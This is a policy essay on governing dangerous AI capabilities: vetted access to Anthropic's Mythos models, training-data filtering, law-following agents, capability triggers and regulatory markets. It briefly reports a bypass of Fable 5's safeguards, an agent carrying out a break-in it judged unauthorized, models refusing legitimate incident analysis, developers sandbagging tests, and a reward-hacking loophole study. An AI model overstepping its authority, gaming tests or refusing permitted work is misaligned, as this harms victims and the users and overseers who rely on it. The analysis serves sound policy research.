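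On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and people could not check, report and repair them fast enough to keep up. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

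Anthropic then tried to widen access. In early June it released Fable 5, a version of the same class of model with safeguards, to the general public, and gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everybody, including the US National Security Agency, which had been using the latest Mythos.

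Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) traces the government's concern to an Amazon report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government let about 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

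By late 2026 vetted access had become a regular product. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a three-tier verification programme that security teams can apply to join. Vetted life scientists can apply for a similar programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price about two-thirds lower than Mythos Preview's. It also states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use. Vetting therefore now determines only who can use the model without the safeguards. An outsider can get the dangerous abilities by bypassing those safeguards or stealing a vetted user's access.

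Anthropic does all this largely by choice. The California and New York statutes don't require developers to vet their users. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could see some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. OpenAI also limited three of its models to selected partners that month, but said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default. No developer can control what its rivals release. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards.

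### Taking dangerous material out of training

Vetting cannot work for open-weight models, so their developers need a safeguard that stays in the model after release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

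The effect was modest. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but this may matter less than it sounds to an attacker who can try again.

Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove because it depends so much on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve. The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only the later training data, the base would have kept whatever it had already learned.

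Filtering training data from the start seems to work better, at least in biology. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained fairly small models without texts related to biological threats. The models stayed poor at the subject even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so an attacker who can find the right papers could get around some of the filtering.

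Moonshot acted voluntarily, and American law does not require developers to filter their training data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, also voluntary, mentions filtering as one way for developers to meet their legal duty to reduce systemic risks. A legal duty to filter would make most sense for a narrow subject such as enhancing viruses. It would also have to bind nearly every developer of capable open-weight models, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered model.

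### Agents that refuse to break the law

Zittrain noticed in 2006 that file-sharing programs were removing the central companies that courts had relied on. He predicted that regulators would turn to software developers, and might ask them to write programs that someone could later recall or modify. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, similarly proposes that the law require AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings, to obey important laws even when their users tell them not to.

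O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". A henchman may still obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break one whenever that serves its user and it expects to get away with it. A criminal who replaces ten accomplices with a henchman no longer has to worry that one of them will refuse. If the agent's underlying model refuses, everyone who tries to use that model for crime faces that risk again, including people the police will never identify.

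Under the proposal, the law would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights, without making them legal persons. People would bear the penalties. Anyone who developed or used a henchman might have to pay damages or a fine, and in areas such as government work they might have to show that an agent obeys the law before deploying it. A court could then ask whether a company built its agent to refuse crimes, instead of trying to decide whether the program had criminal intent.

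This is still a proposal, although developers already instruct their agents to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure how far to extend it. They would start with central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let agents take some legal risks.

Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes themselves, but they can understand a law without obeying it. In the Hugging Face break-in, an agent recognised that its access was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. An agent may also lack the facts to tell whether a request is lawful. An authorised security tester and an intruder may type the same request, and a careful criminal can divide an attack into tasks that each look innocent.

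Open-weight models are the biggest problem, because people who strip out their safeguards could remove a disposition to obey the law in the same way. A statute could ban this, but officials would again have to find whoever did it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large computing systems. That might stop someone from running thousands of them at once, but a single altered agent on a rented machine would be much harder to notice.

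### What gatekeeping costs

Kraakman counted harm to innocent third parties as a drawback of gatekeeping. With AI, nearly all users are innocent. Suppose two million people use a model and one in 50,000 of them, or 40 people, plans a break-in. A check that catches 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would stop 36 people planning break-ins and about 20,000 innocent users.

The effect of flagging accounts depends heavily on what the company does next. If staff spend 15 minutes on each flagged account, the reviews take about 5,000 hours. At $50 an hour, they cost $250,000, compared with $1.8 million in losses if each of the 36 break-ins would have cost $50,000. If the company instead blocks everyone it flags, 20,000 people lose a tool they may need for their work, and most of that harm never appears in the company's financial records.

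Gatekeepers also have to monitor what users do. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse, although it is developing a system that would run these checks while the data stays in the customer's own storage. Detailed monitoring by cloud providers could expose trade secrets such as training methods. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of AI users. CDT (2012), a paper from a digital rights group, argued that duties to police users leave less room for expression and innovation online.

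Gatekeeping gives the gatekeeper a good deal of power. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo warns that badly designed duties can give private companies "unaccountable authority". Anthropic decides which security teams may use its strongest tools, and a team it turns away may have no alternative.

Officials can also misuse their power to restrict access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, and some people suspected it of singling out Anthropic because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to HEAL Security, the order relied partly on a rule meant for foreign military-intelligence users, which officials applied to every foreign user of a product that Anthropic said hundreds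 of millions of people used.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called for a transparent process set out in a statute. This demand is sensible regardless of who makes it. A law could require officials to give reasons, let a court review them quickly, and give rejected users a right of appeal.

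Restrictions also hinder research and defence. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected to the June order because it was hampering their work. Hugging Face had the same problem when leading commercial models refused to help it analyse a break-in to its own systems. Similarly, a model without virology knowledge is of little use to someone designing a vaccine.

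### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for measures that reduce harm without controlling who can use a model, and argue that these become more important as the number of developers grows. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

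Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In the warehouse example, where a computer worm shut down the refrigeration, agreements between countries to prosecute hackers might have discouraged the attack (avoidance). Better-protected controls might have kept the worm out (defence), and a back-up cooling system might have saved the food once the refrigeration failed (remedy). None of these measures requires knowing which model the criminal used or stopping other people from using it.

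Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a related argument in a 2025 essay that Curl and Rozenshtein cite. Toner thinks trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities is the wrong approach to misuse, because the controls would have to become more and more invasive as costs fell. Toner would instead prepare during what the essay calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Project Glasswing is an attempt to do that for software.

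The buffer may be short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders at exploiting software flaws, so the buffer may be somewhat longer for hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If developers can catch up that way, releasing a model to the public, even with safeguards, may shorten the buffer.

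Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that they repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h months. After a buffer of B months, the share still exposed is

2^(−B/h).

| Time to repair half the remaining machines | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

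If repairs have a half-life of three months, extending the buffer from four months to seven cuts the exposed share from 40% to 20%. Shortening the half-life to one month cuts the share to 6% without extending the buffer. Governments might therefore gain more by paying people to maintain widely used free software, or by making manufacturers supply updates, than by delaying the spread of a model for a few more months. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of connected products to supply updates, though most of it does not apply until December 2027.

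Real repairs are less regular than this. Some small businesses never make them, so the last few per cent may stay exposed for years. The buffer is also longest for those who learn of the danger first, such as Anthropic's partners, who could start work in April 2026.

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, but they accept that restriction may be the only option for some harms, such as those from nuclear weapons. Engineered pathogens fall in between. Better ventilation would help even against an unidentified virus, and governments can prepare to make vaccines faster. But refitting schools and hospitals takes years, so controls on DNA orders and on virology in open-weight models would have to hold for much longer than the few months' head start that defenders might get against hackers.

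## Deciding when new law is needed and letting it change faster

Legislators cannot rewrite every rule that AI might upset, so they need a way to choose. In a 2025 article for The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier proposed that legislatures pass new AI laws only for capabilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few well-resourced actors, and leave everything else to existing law, perhaps with modest changes. He wants new laws to spare what he calls "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and software that schedules medical appointments. Small companies often can't afford the compliance departments that large ones use to deal with broad AI rules.

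### Four cases for Frazier's test

Frazier leaves deepfakes to existing law because he sees them as a continuation of older kinds of deception. Existing law worked well in one early case. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 statute on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered cloned voices.

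Existing law worked less well against fake nude images. People could already make them with photo-editing software, so under Frazier's test an app that makes one in seconds is only an intensification. But the app let schoolchildren make fake nudes of their classmates, which had once taken skill and patience. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish such images without consent and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Frazier's test doesn't settle whether that was a modest change to existing law or a new law.

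Privacy is the case where Frazier admits reasonable people might disagree. Many privacy rules rely on consent, meaning a company tells people what it wants to collect and they agree or refuse. But AI can work out facts that nobody disclosed. It may find signs of depression in someone's writing, or combine shopping and travel records into a profile that neither would reveal alone. Frazier counts this as a new capability, partly because people cannot consent to sharing something they don't yet know about themselves.

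The American retailer Target was predicting pregnancies from shopping records before 2012, and the change since then is mostly that more companies can do the same. In the EU, existing law already covered some of these inferences. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, as a spouse's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. The same capability might therefore require a new statute in the United States but not in the EU.

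Frazier thinks cyberattack passes the test because AI systems can find new weaknesses and exploit them without human direction. But the answer depends on how one describes the capability. Teenagers have been breaking into small companies' websites for decades, and AI has only intensified that. Until recently, though, it was close to impossible for one person to break into more than 100 companies for about $5,000, as the Cairn hacker did. A legislator who wants a new law can usually find a description that makes the capability sound new. Judges face the same choice of description when they state the rule of a precedent.

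Biological weapons fit the test best, because until recently only a few states could hope to develop them. Frazier would require supervised access to AI systems that can predict how proteins fold or optimise genetic sequences. He would also fund the detection of engineered pathogens and faster vaccine production. The access rule is surprisingly broad for someone who worries about burdening harmless software. It would cover AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein structures, which is free to download and which biologists use routinely.

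Legislators also can't use the test to decide when to act. If AI let untrained people make a pathogen, that would plainly be a new capability, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear sign that mid-2025 models had this effect.

### When a change of degree is enough

Frazier's distinction between new capabilities and intensified ones is hardest to defend when the main change is how many people have a capability. Crootof and Ard treat once-rare activities becoming common as a source of legal uncertainty in its own right. States could always pressure one another without force, for example through economic sanctions. Computer attacks now let them do widespread damage from a distance without conventional force, and it is unclear how international law should respond.

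A more practical reason to care about numbers is that a surge in break-ins can overwhelm the police, even if each break-in is the same as before.

Legislators would therefore do better to ask why the old rule worked. Attackers may have been few enough to catch, or anyone who could do that much damage may also have had the money to compensate the victims. If AI has changed that, something needs to change in response, even if the capability is old. More investigators or compulsory software updates might do more good than a statute about AI. Frazier's test is still a reasonable way to set priorities, and he offers it as a guide rather than a rigid classification.

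### Naming the technology or the harm

Once legislators decide to act, they have to choose how closely to tie the law to a particular technology. Crootof and Ard give the example of a park rule that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people. The ban on AK-47s is technology-specific and the ban on hurting people is technology-neutral, with the others in between. Technological specificity is separate from precision. A night-time noise limit of 50 decibels is exact without naming a technology, while a duty to use leaf blowers courteously is vague even though it names one.

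A technology-neutral rule is less likely to leave a gap when a new technology appears. American copyright law covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Such rules can also leave companies free to decide how to comply. Rwanda set a safety standard for civilian drones and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. But a neutrally worded rule can still rest on an outdated assumption. A law requiring all lorries to stop regularly so that drivers can rest assumes that every lorry has a driver, so it would needlessly stop driverless ones.

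Technology-specific rules are clearer, which matters most in criminal law, but they go out of date. New York law, for example, still calls for passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator. Paul Ohm, who wrote about the myth of the superuser, sees some benefit in rules going out of date. A rule about telephones loses its force when people move to the internet, which limits the harm if its drafters misunderstood the technology.

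Each kind of drafting has different problems as more people become capable of serious harm. A technology-neutral ban on unauthorised access covers a beginner with an AI agent as well as an expert. But it may also cover harmless people its drafters didn't have in mind, it doesn't help the police find offenders, and it gives more power to the judges and prosecutors who interpret it. Crootof and Ard add that a broad old rule can make a better one harder to pass, because people assume the law already covers the subject.

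A specific rule is easier to follow for newcomers, many of whom have no lawyer. However, the automatic expiry Ohm describes doesn't help if the technology stays the same while more people get it. Suppose a statute regulates machines that make DNA, and its drafters expected a few hundred laboratories to own one. If the price fell to $500, the statute would still apply to every machine, but inspectors could no longer visit them all.

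### Tools for faster change

Legislators can also write a law so that parts of it can change without a new statute. The main ways of doing this differ in who decides on the changes and on what basis.

| Tool | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | What governments or companies have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated threshold | An agency | Technical advice, tests, sometimes public comments | Months to years | EU power to change its compute threshold; a classified US benchmark |
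| Sunset or review clause | The legislature, or an agency for some reviews | Whatever has accumulated by the date | Every few years | US ban on undetectable guns |
| Capability trigger | The legislature in advance, then a testing body | A measurement | Almost at once after the result | US unemployment benefits; AI developers' voluntary promises |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator, one company at a time | Supervised trials | Months | Financial regulators in Britain and South Korea |
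| Registration | The legislature requires it; an agency can suspend it | Developers' disclosures | Suspension could be immediate | Chinese registries; disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| Regulatory market | The government sets goals; licensed private bodies set technical rules | The private bodies' tests | As fast as those bodies revise their methods | Audits in Illinois and a voluntary scheme in California cover parts of it |

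An agency can set a threshold quickly if it does not have to consult the public. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order left them wide discretion over the criteria. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised its testing framework.

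A threshold based on hacking ability measures the danger more directly than one based on the amount of training computation. But outsiders cannot tell whether the White House's threshold is sensible. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the tests nor a starting date, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework remained unpublished.

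In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the order covered, and called the order a de facto licensing system. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Still, developers may not feel free to refuse after seeing the Commerce Department's June order lead Anthropic to switch off two models.

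A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but legislators can renew a law without reconsidering what it says. In 1988 Congress banned guns that metal detectors cannot find, when such guns hardly existed, and set the ban to expire after ten years. The ban came up for its third renewal in December 2013, seven months after Defense Distributed published files for a mostly plastic gun that people could print at home. Some senators wanted to require metal parts that users could not remove, but Congress extended the ban unchanged for another ten years.

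The federal draft that Roll Call reported on in June 2026 would use an expiry date differently, by suspending state AI laws for three years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 before the states could act again.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues that legislatures should decide in advance what should happen if AI develops in various ways. Skladany suggests triggers, which switch a duty on at a certain point, and sliding scales, which tighten it gradually. For instance, a law might restrict access to biological models more as the models improve. AI companies have already promised to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. Skladany thinks these promises are inadequate because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let companies decide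 how much safety is enough.

American unemployment insurance shows how a trigger can measure the wrong thing. Since 1970, workers in a state have qualified for extra weeks of benefits when its unemployment rate passes certain levels. One of the tests also requires the rate to be at least 20% higher than in the previous two years. If unemployment jumps and then stays high, a state can fail that test even though just as many people are out of work, so in 2010 Congress let states compare the rate with a longer period.

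A regulatory sandbox lets a company try something under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of its rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 and accepted 50 of the 146 applications in its first two rounds. Sandboxes cannot do much about attackers, who don't apply for permission, but they may be more useful for defenders. Since 2024 a South Korean sandbox has let selected financial companies use outside AI systems despite the country's rule on separating networks.

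### Registers and private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules for it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes new institutions that would help them learn.

One proposal is a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield first suggested with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what risks they know about. They would not have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as employers check that someone may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would legally have to stop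 using the model.

That would work well for a closed model, but a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model will ignore the register. Hadfield left open whether businesses that run open-weight models internally should have to check it. Hadfield thought open-weight models were still too small to count as frontier models, but they are now only months behind the leading models.

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents that act on their own in the economy. The law already requires corporations to name someone who can receive legal papers, and it could require the same for agents, so that anyone harmed by an agent would know whom to sue. This would help with agents that break contracts or cause accidents, but someone who sets an agent to rob a company would not register it.

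Parts of this already exist. China registers algorithms and chatbots, and New York and Illinois require large developers to make disclosures that the law firm Cooley (2026) calls "registration-style".

Hadfield's more ambitious idea, developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set the required outcome, for example that a model must not help private groups develop a biological weapon more than existing non-AI tools do. It would then license several competing private regulators, each with its own tests and technical requirements. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. A regulator whose methods failed to achieve the government's goal could lose its licence and therefore all its customers.

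Private regulators could pay for good researchers and revise a test in weeks. But they would compete for business from the companies they regulate, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Hadfield replies that losing its licence would be worse for a regulator than losing a customer, and that public officials are open to influence too.

The reply is convincing only if the government can tell when a private regulator has failed. It can for self-driving cars because accidents are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare. Even if ten models each went a year without causing one, the risk could still be as high as 26% per model per year, at the 95% confidence level. Officials would therefore have to judge the private regulators by the same imperfect tests that the regulators use on models.

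American states have begun to build something similar. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the federal draft would go further and have the government license the auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of such bodies, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes them.

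California's version, which the governor signed in September 2026, is weaker. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for recognising independent verification organisations by 2028 and review them regularly. These organisations may take fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. An earlier version would have created a commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards, but legislators removed both provisions in August. California will therefore recognise expert examiners without defining a safe model, a decision Hadfield wanted the government to keep.

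### A trigger based on novices

Suppose a statute imposes strict duties on a model's developer, such as vetting users and keeping the weights private, once an official test shows that untrained people can use the model to complete a dangerous laboratory task. Officials give 100 untrained people access to the model and have them attempt a harmless procedure that requires the same skills. The duties begin if at least 20 succeed.

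The test will sometimes give the wrong result by chance alone. The table shows how the probability that it triggers the duties depends on the share of all novices who could succeed with the model's help.

| True success rate | Chance of triggering with 100 novices | With 400 novices (80 must succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 15% | 11% | Less than 1% |
| 20% | 54% | 52% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% |

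If 15% of novices can succeed with a model, it has an 11% chance of triggering the duties by luck. If officials test ten such models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68%. Using 400 novices nearly removes this problem, but requires four times as many people and much more laboratory space.

A larger trial would not correct other errors. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker, which makes the model look safer than it is. But officials also give the volunteers materials and a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. A control group without the model would show how much the model helped, but a small trial can easily miss an important difference. Suppose 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it. With 100 people in each group, researchers would fail to detect the difference about three times in four. Yet among a million people who wanted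 to try, that difference would mean 50,000 more people able to succeed.

Both developers and officials could game the test. A developer could submit a version that refuses every question about viruses, so the statute should require a test with the safeguards removed. If officials published the task, a developer could train its model to do badly at that task while keeping related skills, so officials could instead draw the task at random from a secret list. A developer could also publish the weights before the trial ended. The statute would have to forbid that, and the ban would be a temporary licence requirement. Officials who want the duties to begin could, for example, count biology graduates as novices.

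The developer might then sue. An American court would ask whether the agency had considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision. Since 2024, judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency, so they would settle any dispute over who is a "novice". Keeping the task secret makes the test harder to game but also harder to defend in court, because the developer will demand to see the task, though a judge could inspect it privately.

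If the trial took four months and a court then suspended the duties for a year, the duties would begin 16 months after testing started. Open-weight developers catch up faster than that, so by then anyone could probably download a similar model.

Legislators could reduce the delay by using two triggers. A quick written test of the model would trigger light duties, such as reporting and a short ban on releasing the weights. The trial with novices would then determine whether stricter duties followed. The statute could also set a deadline for the court and keep the duties in force until it rules. False alarms would then cost some developers a lot, which is easier to justify when the risk is a pandemic than when it is fraud.

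### How much Congress can hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and so limits how much of that power Congress can delegate. A capability trigger should survive a challenge on this ground. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law that restored trade restrictions if the president declared a certain fact about foreign countries' behaviour, and it has accepted similar laws since. Congress may also let an agency fill in details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and it rejected another challenge of this kind in 2025.

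Courts are more suspicious when an agency uses an old, general power for something very important. In 2022 the Supreme Court said that such cases require clear authorisation from Congress. An agency that tried to control open-weight models under a statute that predates them might therefore lose in court. A legislature that wants flexible rules on AI has to grant the power explicitly.

Another problem for regulatory markets is that Congress may not give governmental power to private bodies that the government doesn't supervise. Hadfield cites FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the agency had reviewed the decision, because doing so was probably unconstitutional. A private AI regulator that could effectively shut a developer out of the market would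 probably need the same kind of review, which would remove some of the speed that makes regulatory markets attractive.

### Control by companies and voters

Flexible rules give companies more decisions to influence. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of California's commission and safety standards but still argued that the remaining scheme was premature. That is ordinary lobbying and doesn't prove that companies captured the process. But once an agency or private body can change a threshold by itself, companies can keep lobbying that body long after voters have stopped paying attention.

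Skladany argues that adaptive laws would make regulation more predictable for companies, because they would know in advance the legal consequences of each development. This is true if the trigger is clear and published. It is less true if a company can't tell whether its next model will meet the trigger until it has paid for the training, and it is not true if the trigger is a classified benchmark.

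Voters have a related complaint, that a trigger may impose duties years after the legislators who wrote it have left office. The best protection is to separate the political choice from the measurement. Elected legislators should write into the statute how many novices must succeed before the public deserves protection, because that number depends on how much risk is acceptable. Scientists should then do the counting. Legislators can still change the number later.

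### Loopholes that AI can find

Even a rule that changes quickly may fail if people find ways round it faster. Finding a good loophole has usually taken an expensive lawyer, so the number of people who could do it was also small. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fairly small open-weight model could do it.

Researchers took 32 real sets of rules that officials had later amended to close loopholes, including one on airline tickets, and removed the amendments. An AI model proposed plans for getting the best outcome under the rules, a second model simulated the results, and the researchers trained the first to repeat whatever scored well. They didn't ask it to look for loopholes. Each time a loophole worked, the system added a rule to block it, and the model tried again.

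The model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. In the airline case, its plan matched nine of the ten amendments. One trick was to book a cheaper flight that connected in the traveller's real destination and get off there. In longer runs, the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds despite the new rules, and its later plans often kept the old trick while appearing to obey the rule against it. Making the penalties 20 times larger mostly delayed the discoveries.

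These results are less alarming than they look. Many of the historical loopholes are famous, so the model's original training data probably described them. Without the extra training, asking the model for many plans recovered 54% of them, so the extra training added only seven percentage points. In 20 fictional settings with planted loopholes, the model with extra training did worse than this simpler method, finding 52% of the loopholes compared with 61%. Another AI model judged whether the plans matched the loopholes, although its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. No court or official had the chance to reject any of the plans.

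Even so, the untrained model's 54% may matter more for law. If a small model that anyone can download finds about half of the known loopholes without special training, people who could never afford a tax lawyer can look for them too. Officials who relied on few people knowing about a loophole will have to close it sooner.

Liu and colleagues suggest running a proposed rule through the same kind of training before it takes effect, with human experts checking what the model finds. For the novice trigger, drafters could ask a model how a developer might avoid the duties, and fix any weaknesses it finds before developers have a reason to exploit them. They would have to repeat this as models improved.

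Drafters can also add a broad standard to back up the detailed rules. Since 2013, British tax law has let officials cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it complies with every other rule. A similar clause could stop an AI developer from splitting one dangerous model into two that each pass the test. But such a clause would make the law less predictable for honest companies and would be much harder to justify in criminal law.
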